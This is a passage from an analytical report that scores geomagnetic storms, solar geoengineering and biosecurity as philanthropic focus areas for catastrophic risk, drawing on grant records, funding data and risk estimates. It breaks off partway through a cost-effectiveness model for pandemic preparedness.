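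Later studies disagree about whether the data can show how strong a storm could get. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) applies extreme value theory to the years 1957 to 2014 and finds a maximum possible strength of about −851 nT, which would make the 1859 storm roughly as strong as storms can get. But Love (2019), in *Some experiments in extreme-value statistical modeling of magnetic superstorm intensities*, found that there were too few Dst data to give a useful estimate of any such maximum. The best working estimate of the storm's probability seems to be 3 to 12 per cent per decade. This implies a chance of about 26 to 72 per cent over a century, so a funder should assume that the storm may well come.

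### Whether transformers would survive

Roodman then considered what the storm would do. In *Coming Down to Earth* (2015), Roodman weighed four kinds of evidence on transformers, and the four conflicted.

Individual transformers have failed during or after past geomagnetic storms. In Québec, the 1989 storm disabled two transformers through a surge from hydroelectric dams as the grid collapsed, not through current from the storm itself. Storm currents did burn out transformers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The plant was unusually exposed because it stood on electrically resistant rock beside the sea, and even there the shutdown came ten days later. In South Africa, eight transformers began to deteriorate after the storms of October 2003 and failed over weeks or months. Engineers had thought the country was too close to the equator to be at risk.

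Graphs by Kappenman also gave cause for concern, showing that failures of high-voltage transformers in the United States had jumped after the stormy years of 1982 and 1989. Roodman couldn't get the underlying data, but he was reasonably confident that the storms were a major cause.

Field tests were more reassuring. Japanese engineers passed 200 amps through a scaled-down transformer of the type they believed most vulnerable. Its temperature rose by 110°C over 20 to 30 minutes and then levelled off. The engineers judged that this would have little effect on its working life. Tests in Finland and Québec gave similar results. But the currents in these tests were steady, unlike those in a storm, and the Finnish transformer was new and carrying no normal load.

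Girgis and Vedante, who worked for a transformer manufacturer, used a computer model to calculate that the great majority of transformers would avoid serious damage. They blamed past failures on old designs or poor construction. Their model was proprietary, and they published few details. Roodman thought it unwise to rely on a manufacturer's word about its own products when so many lives might be at stake.

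He suggested that moderate currents might do more harm over months than extreme ones do in minutes, because they are too weak to trip the safety equipment but strong enough to damage insulation. This would explain why only a handful of transformers failed during the 1989 storm but failures rose over the following year. If he is right, a great storm could wear out hundreds of transformers at lower latitudes over the next year and exhaust the supply of spares. But the damage might also be gradual enough for utilities to keep up with it.

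Roodman found the alarming claims exaggerated but still called for more research. Hardly anyone had done the relevant experiments, which are easier to run than most in the social sciences, and he thought a few million dollars might prevent losses in the trillions. A $5 million programme would break even if it had a 1-in-200,000 chance of preventing a $1 trillion loss. The argument is sound, but it would also justify research on many other unlikely disasters, so it does not show that storms should become a focus area.

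### The storm of May 2024

The strongest geomagnetic storm in two decades hit the North American grid in May 2024. *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (Olson, 2026) reports the findings of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the industry. The storm produced the highest currents in a database that goes back to 2013, exceeding 90 amps in five of NERC's six regions. The grid stayed stable for all three days, and no customer lost power because of the storm. Utilities reported only five notable equipment events, and in one of these the operators had reduced a generator's output themselves.

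Early warning from government forecasters helped. New Zealand's grid operator, Transpower, had prepared a plan to switch off lines in a sequence that reduces the currents, and used it that night. The peak current was 113 amps, according to Oughton, Renton and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions*. Without the plan, it would have reached at least 200 amps.

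The 2024 storm tested procedures well but equipment only moderately. The highest ground voltage that year was about 12 volts per kilometre, according to a model of the US grid, compared with about 25 in a once-a-century storm. Love and colleagues estimate that a storm like 1859's would induce voltages 55 per cent higher than the 1989 storm did. This agrees with Roodman's conclusion that the worst storms are less than twice as strong as modern ones, but a grid that copes with one level of stress may still fail at twice that level.

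### The British worst case

Britain's expert group on space weather still uses a worst case of 5,000 nT per minute, slightly higher than Kappenman's disputed figure. Hapgood and colleagues base it partly on his calculation for the 1921 storm. They also cite an independent statistical study of magnetic records from northern Europe, in which 5,000 is near the top of the plausible range for a once-a-century storm. The figure may therefore be reasonable even though one of the calculations behind it was faulty.

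They draw a much milder conclusion from it than Kappenman did. In their scenario, the field changes that fast in a single spike lasting one to five minutes, over a few hundred kilometres at most. Kappenman had assumed changes of 2,400 to 4,800 nT per minute along a band 3,000 miles long. A local spike could cover much of Britain, cause regional blackouts and damage some transformers, but it could not wreck a continent's grid.

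### What a very rare storm might cost

Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, built the kind of public model Roodman had asked for. They estimated ground voltages across the United States from four decades of storms and calculated the resulting currents at about 10,000 substations. They then estimated the chance that each substation would fail and counted the people and businesses it served.

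A storm expected once in 250 years would cut off power to about 5.7 million people and cost $2.04 billion a day, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of $1.86 billion to $2.22 billion. A once-a-century storm would cut off power to 4.1 million people and cost $1.45 billion a day. Kappenman's earlier scenario put regions with 130 million people at risk.

The model counts only transformers that overheat. It leaves out voltage collapse and cascading failures, which caused the Québec blackout, so many more people could lose power than it estimates. But grids can recover fairly quickly from blackouts of that kind. The model also gives a cost per day without estimating how many days repairs would take, which is a more serious omission for a funder worried about a global catastrophe.

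Other assumptions push the estimate up. The model exposes every site to its own worst voltage at the same moment, which no real storm would do. It also assumes that a typical transformer has a 50 per cent chance of failing at 75 amps per phase. The 75-amp figure comes from a US standard. As Verma and colleagues point out, the standard requires engineers to assess overheating at that level, and nobody has shown that transformers fail there.

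The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. When the researchers compared the model's currents with measurements from May 2024, the correlation ranged from 0.02 at one site to 0.70 at another. Verma and colleagues, two of whom worked on the national model, also cite an estimate from that model for the same 250-year storm of $1.81 billion a day, a figure outside the interval. The estimate is best read as a few billion dollars a day.

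*A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (Bor, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the damage that other natural hazards could do to the same grid.

| Hazard | Scenario | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing rain with strong wind | Once in 50 years | $85.16 billion |
| Tornadoes | Strongest recorded at each site, 1996–2024 | $4.93 billion |
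| River floods | Once in 100 years | $3.59 billion |
| Earthquakes | Once in 475 years | $3.02 billion |
| Geomagnetic storm | Once in 250 years | $2.07 billion |

The comparison is rough because the scenarios are not equally rare and each assumes that the hazard strikes the whole country at once. Tornadoes cannot do this, and Bor and colleagues call the ice scenario an upper-bound stress test. A geomagnetic storm can affect a continent in one night, so this assumption inflates its figure less. Even so, in the table geomagnetic storms fall among the ordinary hazards that utilities and governments already have to manage.

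### Protecting the grid and paying for it

Engineers can stop the current, redirect it or prepare to replace the equipment it destroys. The costs in the table come from different countries and are only a guide.

| Measure | How it helps | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching plan | Operators disconnect selected lines to reduce the currents | NZ$250,000 to draw up a plan for New Zealand | Needs warning and practice |
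| Blocking devices | Stop the current at a transformer's connection to the ground | NZ$2 million each | Can push current into neighbouring transformers |
| Spare transformers | Cut replacement in Britain to one or two months | $1 million to $10 million each | Do not prevent the blackout |
| Shutting down in advance | Protects equipment during the storm | Up to $41.5 billion a day if two thirds of Americans lose power | Ruinous if the forecast is wrong |

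Better forecasts make most of these measures more useful. Bor and colleagues cite a study that estimated Britain's losses from a storm like the one in 1859 at up to £15.9 billion without forecasting and £0.9 billion with improved forecasting.

For New Zealand, Oughton and colleagues estimated that if an extreme storm struck, operating measures such as switching would save up to NZ$330 for every dollar spent, and blocking devices up to NZ$34. If the chance of such a storm is 10 per cent over the next decade, the expected return is about 33 to 1 for the best operating measures and 3 to 1 for the devices, which is still good. The study assumes blackouts would last days, because the operator would take exposed transformers out of service before they burned out.

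The case for blocking devices in the United States is less clear. Kappenman thought that protecting the national grid would cost $1 billion, or about $470,000 for each of the 2,146 transformers in his estimate. At New Zealand's price, the total would be nearer $2.5 billion. If a once-a-century storm would cause a 30-day blackout costing $1.45 billion a day, and the devices prevented all of those losses, they would save an average of $435 million a year and recover the $2.5 billion in about six years. If the blackout would last only three days, recovering the money would take nearly 60 years. Whether the spending is worthwhile therefore depends on how long the blackout would last, which is the figure researchers know least about.

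Utilities have too little reason to pay for protecting the grid themselves. The 1989 storm did about $6.5 million of damage to Hydro-Québec's equipment. A US assessment the following year estimated that a similar blackout in the American Northeast would cost $3 billion to $6 billion, with most of the cost falling on people other than the utilities. Governments and regulators therefore have to push for protection. Canada's government spent $1.2 billion on strengthening the Québec grid after 1989, and Britain's system operator now keeps more spare transformers.

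In the United States, NERC writes the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back. When Open Philanthropy was choosing its focus areas, NERC had only a draft of its main standard on the vulnerability of equipment. Utilities now have to comply with that standard and with another on operating procedures, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Preparing for geomagnetic storms*. They also have to report their measurements to NERC after strong storms.

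The usual budget for a focus area would not cover protecting a large country's grid, but a foundation could pay for independent research or for experts who argue for stricter standards. Such advocacy clearly needed funding in 2013, since Kappenman was paying his own way to NERC meetings where the industry was well represented. Open Philanthropy's staff guessed that research and advocacy would do more good per dollar than paying for equipment.

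### Verdict on the four criteria

**Geomagnetic storms are probably of low importance for a global catastrophic risk, though nobody can rule out an extreme outcome.** A storm like 1859's is quite likely this century, but a lasting disaster also requires the loss of hundreds of transformers, probably on several continents, and then a failure to recover. Suppose the storm has a 50 per cent chance of happening, a 1 per cent chance of doing that much damage and a 5 per cent chance of then putting civilisation on a worse course. The combined risk is 1 in 4,000, far below Berger's threshold of 1 per cent. The last two figures are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten. Both would have to be too low by nearly that much for the risk to reach the threshold.

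**Foundations have neglected geomagnetic storms, but the problem is much less neglected overall.** Open Philanthropy found very little philanthropic work on it in 2014. But utilities, regulators and insurers all had a stake in it, and governments have since paid for much of the research that Roodman wanted. The US National Science Foundation supported the national model, and a British programme that finished in 2024 improved models of currents in the country's grid. The best remaining opportunity is probably to test old transformers under realistic loads and publish the results, because manufacturers and utilities may prefer not to share what they know.

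**Tractability is high.** Engineers know how to reduce the currents, some of the measures are cheap, and New Zealand has shown that a switching plan works in a real storm. Some measures would also protect against the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. A foundation's contribution is harder to predict because the foundation would have to work mainly through regulators and utilities.

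**Urgency is low.** The risk is steady from year to year, so a funder who waits five years faces only a 1.5 to 6 per cent chance that the great storm comes first. Waiting may also bring better evidence, because a storm stronger than 1989's would reveal more about how modern transformers fail than the 2024 storm did, though millions of people might lose power. Love (2021), in *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities*, put the chance of such a storm at about one in four in each solar cycle of roughly 11 years.

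## Assessing solar geoengineering

Unlike geomagnetic storms, which can only do harm, solar geoengineering might prevent one catastrophe or cause another. Open Philanthropy's staff took an interest in it as a last resort against extreme warming, but some of the experts they consulted feared that more attention to the subject would do harm. Karnofsky (2013) wrote in *Geoengineering Research* that he was "extremely wary" of entering a field whose own specialists had this fear.

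### How reflecting sunlight cools the Earth

The method researchers discuss most often imitates volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into tiny droplets that scatter some sunlight back to space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines lowered the Earth's average temperature by about 0.5°C the following year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Geoengineering Research* (2013). The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep releasing sulphur dioxide to maintain the cooling.

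Marine cloud brightening works lower in the atmosphere, with ships spraying fine seawater into low clouds. The salt would give water vapour more particles to condense on, and a cloud with many small droplets reflects more light than one with a few large ones. The idea came from the bright tracks that ships' exhaust leaves in clouds. The effect fades within days, so the method is easy to stop but hard to use globally. It may be better suited to particular dangers. In July 2026, the newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) highlighted a study in *Science Advances* in which targeted brightening weakened the next El Niño.

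Neither method removes carbon dioxide from the air. The oceans would go on acidifying, and the warming would come back once the spraying ended.

### Why one country could act alone

Cutting emissions is expensive, and each country gets only a small share of the benefit from its own cuts, so every country is tempted to leave the work to others. Solar geoengineering creates the opposite problem, because it is cheap enough for one country to fund alone and choose a temperature for everyone else.

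Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment*, estimated that a modest programme would cost about $3.5 billion to set up and then an average of $2.25 billion a year. Dozens of governments could afford that. But the programme would need thousands of flights a year by airliner-sized planes, so nobody could keep it secret, and a country acting alone would have to withstand pressure from everyone who objected. Berger was right that a small country could afford it, but these political obstacles make the fear that one might do it less convincing. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, likewise reports that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the world's temperature.

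A company is in an even weaker position. Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli start-up developing reflective particles, has raised $75 million, which would pay for about twelve days of Smith and Wagner's programme. The company could develop and test a product but would need a government to buy it.

### Four ways to go wrong

Coefficient Giving's *Governance of Solar Radiation Management* describes four ways in which people could handle the technology badly:

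1. Extreme climate change arrives, and nobody uses solar geoengineering in time, although it could have safely reduced the harm.
2. Somebody uses it when they should not, and the side effects are severe.
3. It works for years and then stops suddenly, so that the hidden warming returns quickly.
4. Countries come into conflict over whether to use it, or how much.

Supporters and opponents of solar geoengineering could each fear at least one of these outcomes. The staff argued that better governance would make all four less likely, so a funder could support governance without first deciding whether anyone should use the technology. They used "governance" to mean anything from a code of conduct for researchers to an international treaty.

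The argument is persuasive but slightly oversimplified, because rules that make harmful use less likely will often make necessary use less likely too. Open Philanthropy acknowledged when it made its first grant in the field that governance work might lead to excessive restrictions on research. Governance can help prevent harmful use without hindering necessary use only if it improves decision-makers' judgement, and a funder would struggle to tell whether it had.

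The first failure also looks less likely than it did. The staff put the chance of more than 6.4°C of warming by 2100 at around 10 per cent, while Willis and colleagues put the chance of exceeding even 4°C at under 1 per cent. This greatly weakens the case for solar geoengineering as insurance against the most extreme warming. Governments may still want it for milder warming. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that the United Nations now accepts that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach.

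### Whether a sudden stop would be a catastrophe

The third failure is called termination shock. If the flights stopped while aerosols were offsetting 2°C of warming, most of that warming would return within a decade or two, at 1 to 2°C per decade, compared with roughly a quarter of a degree per decade today. Farmers and ecosystems would have very little time to adapt.

In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp (2021) considered the largest cause for concern about stratospheric aerosols to be the hidden danger of rapid warming if the flights that spread them ended. A shock big enough to end the flights, such as a nuclear war or an extreme geomagnetic storm, would itself be a disaster, and the survivors would then face rapid warming too. Tang and Kemp also worried that heavy use would tie food, politics and climate more closely together, so that a failure in one could spread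 to the others. They thought a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, but called that an optimistic scenario.

In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018), Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that a lasting stop would be fairly easy to prevent. Droplets already in the air would keep cooling the Earth for months after the last flight, which would give someone time to resume spraying. They concluded that if a few powerful countries ran the programme together and kept spare equipment, it should survive all but the most extreme catastrophes. Governments that chose to end the programme could reduce the spraying over decades. Parker had a stake in how people saw the field, because he directed a governance initiative that Open Philanthropy was funding, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him.

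The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the extreme catastrophes that Parker and Irvine set aside are the ones that worried Tang and Kemp. Termination shock therefore matters mainly because it could make another disaster worse. Ord gave a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within a century. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that aerosols are masking a great deal of warming when the war starts, and a 5 per cent chance that the extra warming prevents a recovery that would otherwise have happened. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1 in 2,000. The second and third are guesses, and nuclear war is only one possible trigger, but the risk from termination shock would have to be far higher than this to reach Berger's 1 per cent threshold by itself.

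### What the aerosols might do while they work

Pinatubo also showed some of the side effects. Scientists think the eruption thinned the ozone layer by about 3 per cent on average, and by more near the poles. In some models, sulphate aerosols weaken the Asian monsoon or cause droughts elsewhere. The cooling would also be uneven, with a possible "warming hole" over the North Atlantic, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. One preprint that Solar Geoengineering Updates listed in July 2026 suggests that reflective particles could cause some warming above bright surfaces, such as ice.

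None of these effects looks likely to set civilisation back by itself, but a weaker monsoon could threaten the food supply of very many people and give their governments a reason to retaliate. A general verdict is also difficult because the side effects have to be compared with the effects of the warming that the aerosols would prevent.

The first papers on reflecting sunlight appeared in the 1960s, but Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, wrote that nobody can yet say whether the world could ever use stratospheric aerosols responsibly. Gruener runs Reflective, a non-profit that does and funds such research, and so has an interest in seeing more of it done. Reflective's plan lists 45 research activities, whereas funders now support papers one at a time and in no particular order.

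### Moral hazard and the slippery slope

Many climate scientists avoided solar geoengineering for years because they feared it would weaken support for cutting emissions, as the climate scientist Jessica Wan told O'Callaghan (2026) in *'It's extremely controversial'*. Economists call this problem moral hazard, as when people who have insurance may take less care. Open Philanthropy shared the concern, but noted that the prospect of something so drastic might instead make people take emissions more seriously.

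Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) tested this on more than 650 people in Germany, in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*. Participants could spend money on offsetting carbon emissions, and those who had learned about stratospheric aerosols spent more than those who had not, apparently because the idea alarmed them. The result is reassuring about ordinary citizens, but it is much weaker evidence about the case that matters most, a government under pressure from its oil industry. *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?*, an analysis by the non-profit SRM360, found no evidence that fossil fuel interests had funded such work, though some funders had not disclosed everything they gave.

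A second objection to research is that scientists and companies whose income depends on a technology will tend to argue for the next stage, and small experiments may lead to large ones without anyone deciding that they should. Open Philanthropy's staff called this "slippery slope" the strongest consideration they had found against supporting the field, even by funding governance work, but they judged that the benefits outweighed it. Their judgement was easier to defend when nearly all the researchers were academics, because a company with investors to repay has a much stronger reason to want its product used.

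### The campaign for a non-use agreement

In 2022 a group of academics published an open letter calling for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, and hundreds of researchers signed the letter. The academics argued that nobody can fully know the risks in advance, that hopes of a technical fix weaken climate policy, and that the world has no institutions able to control the technology fairly. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign wants governments to reject public funding, outdoor experiments and patents for the technology, as well as its use. In December 2025, the Africa Group of governments began a dialogue on such an agreement at the United Nations Environment Assembly in Nairobi, according to Solar Geoengineering Updates.

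Supporters of research reply that a ban would keep people from learning about solar geoengineering without making them safer. A government facing an emergency may use aerosols anyway, and research that had found them harmful might have stopped it. The countries that sign a ban are also likely to be the cautious ones, which could leave reckless countries as the only ones working on the technology.

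The reply about reckless countries is weaker than it sounds. Large-scale use would be visible and would need powerful backers, so a strong norm against it could deter even a government that hadn't signed an agreement. The reply about ignorance is better, since a ban on public research would do little to stop a country that had its own reasons to proceed, and would leave others without independent evidence when they argued against it. A non-use agreement is also a form of governance, so a funder who wants better decisions has to accept that one of them may be a ban.

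### Open Philanthropy's grants

In early 2015 the funder thought solar geoengineering promising enough that it might hire a specialist. It chose biosecurity and AI instead, but kept making occasional grants for solar geoengineering. The table combines the amounts in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Solar Radiation Management"* with a smaller, later grant listed in Good Ventures' *American University*.

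| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative | $500,000 |
| 2016 | American University, Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment | $76,234 |
| 2016 | Harvard University, Solar Geoengineering Research Program | $2,500,000 |
| 2017 | University of California, Los Angeles, work on governance | $776,095 |
| 2017 | Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative | $2,000,000 |
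| 2021 | The same initiative, renamed Degrees | $7,000,000 |
| 2022 | American University, Shuchi Talati's governance initiative | $200,000 |

These grants add up to about $13 million over eight years, far less than a focus area would have received.

Nearly three quarters of the money went to the organisation now called Degrees. It takes no position on whether anyone should use solar geoengineering, and tries to involve developing countries, which are among the most exposed to climate change. The first grant paid mainly for staff and regional meetings. The 2017 grant also supported a research fund for scientists modelling the effects of solar geoengineering on their own regions, as Open Philanthropy's *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative* explains. The 2021 grant was originally $5 million, but the amount changed in September 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Degrees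 Initiative*.

Clifford (2023), in *Facebook co-founder Moskovitz funds research into cooling the Earth*, reported that the money had reached its intended recipients, with Degrees using it for $900,000 of research grants to scientists in 14 countries, from Benin to Thailand. By 2026 the organisation had spent or committed $8.2 million for researchers in 27 countries, according to SRM360's *What’s New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?*. These figures are good evidence that the field has grown, but it is much harder to say whether that growth has improved anybody's decisions. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2015 that including these experts might not improve governance.

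Harvard's programme faced more difficulties. Open Philanthropy (2017) admired its leader, the physicist David Keith, but worried that Harvard might not need the money and that the work might come too early to affect any decision. Harvard scientists had planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they cancelled a test flight over Sweden that would have released no material, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people. They abandoned the experiment in 2024. Keith now leads a larger effort at the University of Chicago, and the Harvard programme helps to run a yearly workshop on the social science of solar geoengineering. Solar Geoengineering Updates announced the fourth workshop for September 2026.

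Open Philanthropy forecast an 80 per cent chance that it would consider the Harvard grant a success after ten years, around the end of 2026. The programme trained researchers and published useful work, including Wagner's on costs, so the funder could reasonably call it a success. But its scientists' most prominent experiment failed for lack of public consent, a problem that one might have expected a governance programme to foresee.

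### How the money grew

Worldwide funding for solar geoengineering rose from $19.1 million in 2011 to 2015 to $214 million in 2021 to 2025, according to SRM360. That is 11 times as much, or more than 8 times as much after inflation. Funders had publicly committed another $154 million for 2026 onwards.

| Source of money | Through 2025 | Committed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $102 million | $101 million |
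| Governments | $87.5 million | About $53 million |
| Companies and investors | $77.5 million | None known |

These figures predate a correction in November 2026, when SRM360's *SRM Funding* (2026) removed $9.1 million of German money that had mostly paid for other work and moved $3.7 million from future commitments to past funding. This lowers the committed total to about $150 million. Funding still grew about elevenfold or more, whichever years the German money belonged to.

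Berger's figure of about $10 million a year is not directly comparable with these. Open Philanthropy's 2013 tally of $11 million a year included the full value of some grants that were only partly about solar geoengineering. SRM360 tries to count only the relevant part, and its average for 2011 to 2015 is less than $4 million a year. Comparing the recent average of about $43 million a year with Berger's figure gives fourfold growth, which underestimates how much the field has changed.

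The count is also incomplete. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026), a German group that opposes the technology, found 78 research projects funded between 2020 and 2025, of which only 35 had a reported value. China has disclosed just $1.8 million. SRM360 calls its own total conservative. Two members of its board work for Degrees and Reflective, which it tracks, but this gives no particular reason to doubt the trend.

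Stardust's $75 million makes up 28 per cent of all known funding to date. Without it, the total for 2021 to 2025 would be $139 million, still about seven times the total for 2011 to 2015. The British government has become the largest public funder, mainly through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has a budget of £56.8 million for research on cooling the climate. Two foundations, Quadrature and Simons, have each spent or committed $50 million. Coefficient Giving, with $16.7 million, now ranks seventh.

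### Whether a grant is still worth as much

If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, an extra dollar for the field now does about an eleventh as much good as it did in the early 2010s. That estimate is probably about right for climate modelling and other general research, which several large funders now support. In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought the governance initiative was unlikely to get as much as $500,000 from anyone else, but it would be hard to say the same of a good research group today.

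The calculation is different for governance, because the new money may also have raised the chance of a bad decision. If spending on independent governance has quadrupled, but so has the harm that governance could prevent, a governance grant is worth as much as before. Nobody has measured either quantity, but several changes suggest that the preventable harm has grown. A company is looking for government customers, public agencies are planning outdoor tests, and *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and firms increasingly seek a strategic advantage from the technology while governance lags behind.

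Independent experts have also become scarcer. Stardust told SRM360 that it had relationships with more than two dozen other organisations, and it funds some university researchers, though it has not disclosed the full extent. Experts who take money from a company are badly placed to judge its product. Richer countries have provided more than 99 per cent of known funding and received 97 per cent of it, although solar geoengineering would affect the whole world. A funder with no stake in the outcome could still do a lot of good by paying for independent checks on safety claims, or for advisers to governments that have none.

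So the new funding lowers the value of a typical grant, but probably not of every grant. The best grants would now be narrower than they were in 2015, when almost any competent work helped to build the field.

### Companies, experiments and bans in 2026

Stardust planned controlled airborne experiments for April 2026 (*Solar Geoengineering in 2025*) and revealed the composition of its sunlight-reflecting particle in May (Geoengineering News, 2026, *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*). It wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). A much smaller company, Make Sunsets, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to the public. Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments in 2023 after the company launched balloons there. By December 2026, Make Sunsets had 13 months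 of cash left (Kloosterman, 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?*). Its difficulties suggest that the private market for cooling is small.

ARIA's programme consists mostly of computer modelling, natural observations and work on ethics, but it allows a few small outdoor experiments for questions that models cannot answer. The Heinrich Böll Foundation counted five projects that intend to test outdoors. A coalition of organisations has been writing common rules for such research, and ARIA has said it will work towards becoming the first institution to adopt them, according to NRDC's *Global Partners Announce New Platform to Put Research Governance Principles into Practice*. The rules are voluntary, so a company could choose to follow its own instead.

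Opposition has grown too, and in the United States it often comes from people who distrust any tampering with the weather. Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024 and Florida did so in 2025. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) reported further bills and the US withdrawal from global climate bodies. State bans may stop local experiments, but they cannot stop another country from spraying the stratosphere above those states, and a treaty without the United States would be much weaker.

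People in the field now discuss solar geoengineering more openly. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News reported that they were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

### How it scores on the four criteria

The *importance* of solar geoengineering is moderate and unusually hard to estimate. By the guesses above, sudden termination adds a risk of perhaps 1 in 2,000. Conflict between major powers could easily add more, since it could happen without a prior disaster. The total may still fall short of Berger's 1 per cent. The possible benefit of solar geoengineering also adds to its importance, but the extreme warming that first drew the funder to the subject now looks considerably less likely.

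*Neglectedness* has changed most. In 2014 a foundation could become one of the field's largest funders in the world for a few million dollars a year. The field still receives far less than the roughly $15 billion that philanthropists gave to climate mitigation in 2024, but that comparison makes it look more neglected than it is, because much of the useful work is cheap. The remaining gaps are in independent oversight and in poorer countries.

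*Tractability* is the weakest point. Funders can train researchers and bring officials together, as Degrees has shown, but many steps lie between that work and a wiser decision decades later. Some of the work could make things worse. Funders can reduce that risk by supporting people who have no stake in whether the technology goes ahead, including some who want to ban it.

*Urgency* has risen since 2014. Large-scale use is probably at least a decade away because no suitable fleet of aircraft exists. But the rules for outdoor tests and the role of private companies are being settled now, and both will be harder to change once governments have signed contracts.

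## Assessing biosecurity

Unlike solar geoengineering or geomagnetic storms, pandemics have killed millions of people, so a funder has real outbreaks to learn from. But the pandemics that most worry this kind of funder would come from human action, and there is little past evidence about those.

### Where a pandemic could come from

Natural pandemics are the most likely kind, because new diseases keep reaching people without anyone releasing them, but evolution limits their severity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, pointed out that a pathogen often spreads less well as it becomes deadlier. To wipe out humanity, it would also have to reach remote communities and overcome rare genetic resistance. But these limits do not protect every population. Some Native American peoples lost 86 to 98 per cent of their members after Europeans brought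 diseases to which they had no immunity.

Laboratory accidents are rarer, but some scientists study pathogens that could start a pandemic if they escaped. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the yearly chance that an accident in the United States would start one at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this figure to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that only a quarter of such research is American. The result is a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year, or 2 to 55 per cent over a century.

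Terrorists have so far killed very few people with biological weapons. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents recorded between 1972 and 2014, only one was deadly, killing five people. States have done far more harm. During the Second World War, one of Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports that biosecurity professionals said biological weapons are difficult to make. But an attacker could choose or alter a pathogen for the harm it does, whereas evolution does not select for harm. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave engineered pandemics a 2 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, forty times the figure for natural pandemics.

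Past attacks are weak evidence about how bad the worst possible one could be. Studies of chemical and biological terrorism suggest that an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about a third as likely. If that pattern held for attacks of any size, most of the expected deaths would come from attacks far larger than any in history. But the pattern was fitted to small incidents, and the difficulty of making such weapons is a good reason to doubt that it holds for much larger attacks.

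### Why biosecurity ranked first in 2015

In early 2015, Open Philanthropy thought biosecurity was more likely than any other risk on its list, except possibly AI, to disrupt civilisation on a massive scale. It was also fairly convinced that preparations could be better. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity* cites a 2011 assessment by the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center that gave the United States an F on five of seven measures of readiness for a global biological crisis.

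Biosecurity was attractive partly because the same work, such as finding a faster way to develop vaccines, could help against both next year's influenza and an engineered pathogen decades later. Work with visible short-term benefits is easier to sustain, but the staff recognised that it might drift away from the larger danger. For example, a grant to improve seasonal vaccines could succeed without helping against an attack designed to defeat vaccines.

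The US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, but less than a tenth of that went to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity. The rest went to programmes that also served other purposes, such as general medical research and disaster planning. Most foundations, by contrast, had left the field. The Sloan Foundation had closed its programme after spending $44 million between 2000 and 2010, and Carnegie and MacArthur had also withdrawn. The only dedicated philanthropic programme the staff could find, at the Skoll Global Threats Fund, appeared to have spent about $1.5 million in 2011.

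Three foundations have left biosecurity, which might be a warning to the next one. But the director of Sloan's programme told Open Philanthropy that many of the programme's grantees were still working in the field. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests Sloan helped to build something lasting.

The field also offered many places to intervene, including city health departments, national governments, international bodies, companies and charities. Some of the gaps looked cheap to fill. In 2017 the office supporting the international treaty against biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while its counterpart for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. The range of options made the field hard to learn, which was one reason the funder wanted a specialist to lead its biosecurity work.

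### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate whether spending on the very worst outcomes was worthwhile. They used a simple formula:

cost per life-year saved = *C* ÷ (*N* × *L* × *R*)

*C* is the cost of bringing health systems around the world up to minimum international standards for a century, about $250 billion. *N* is the expected number of extinction events in that century. *L* is the number of life-years each would destroy, about 10¹⁶, assuming that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years. *R* is the share of the risk that the spending removes, assumed to be 1 per cent.

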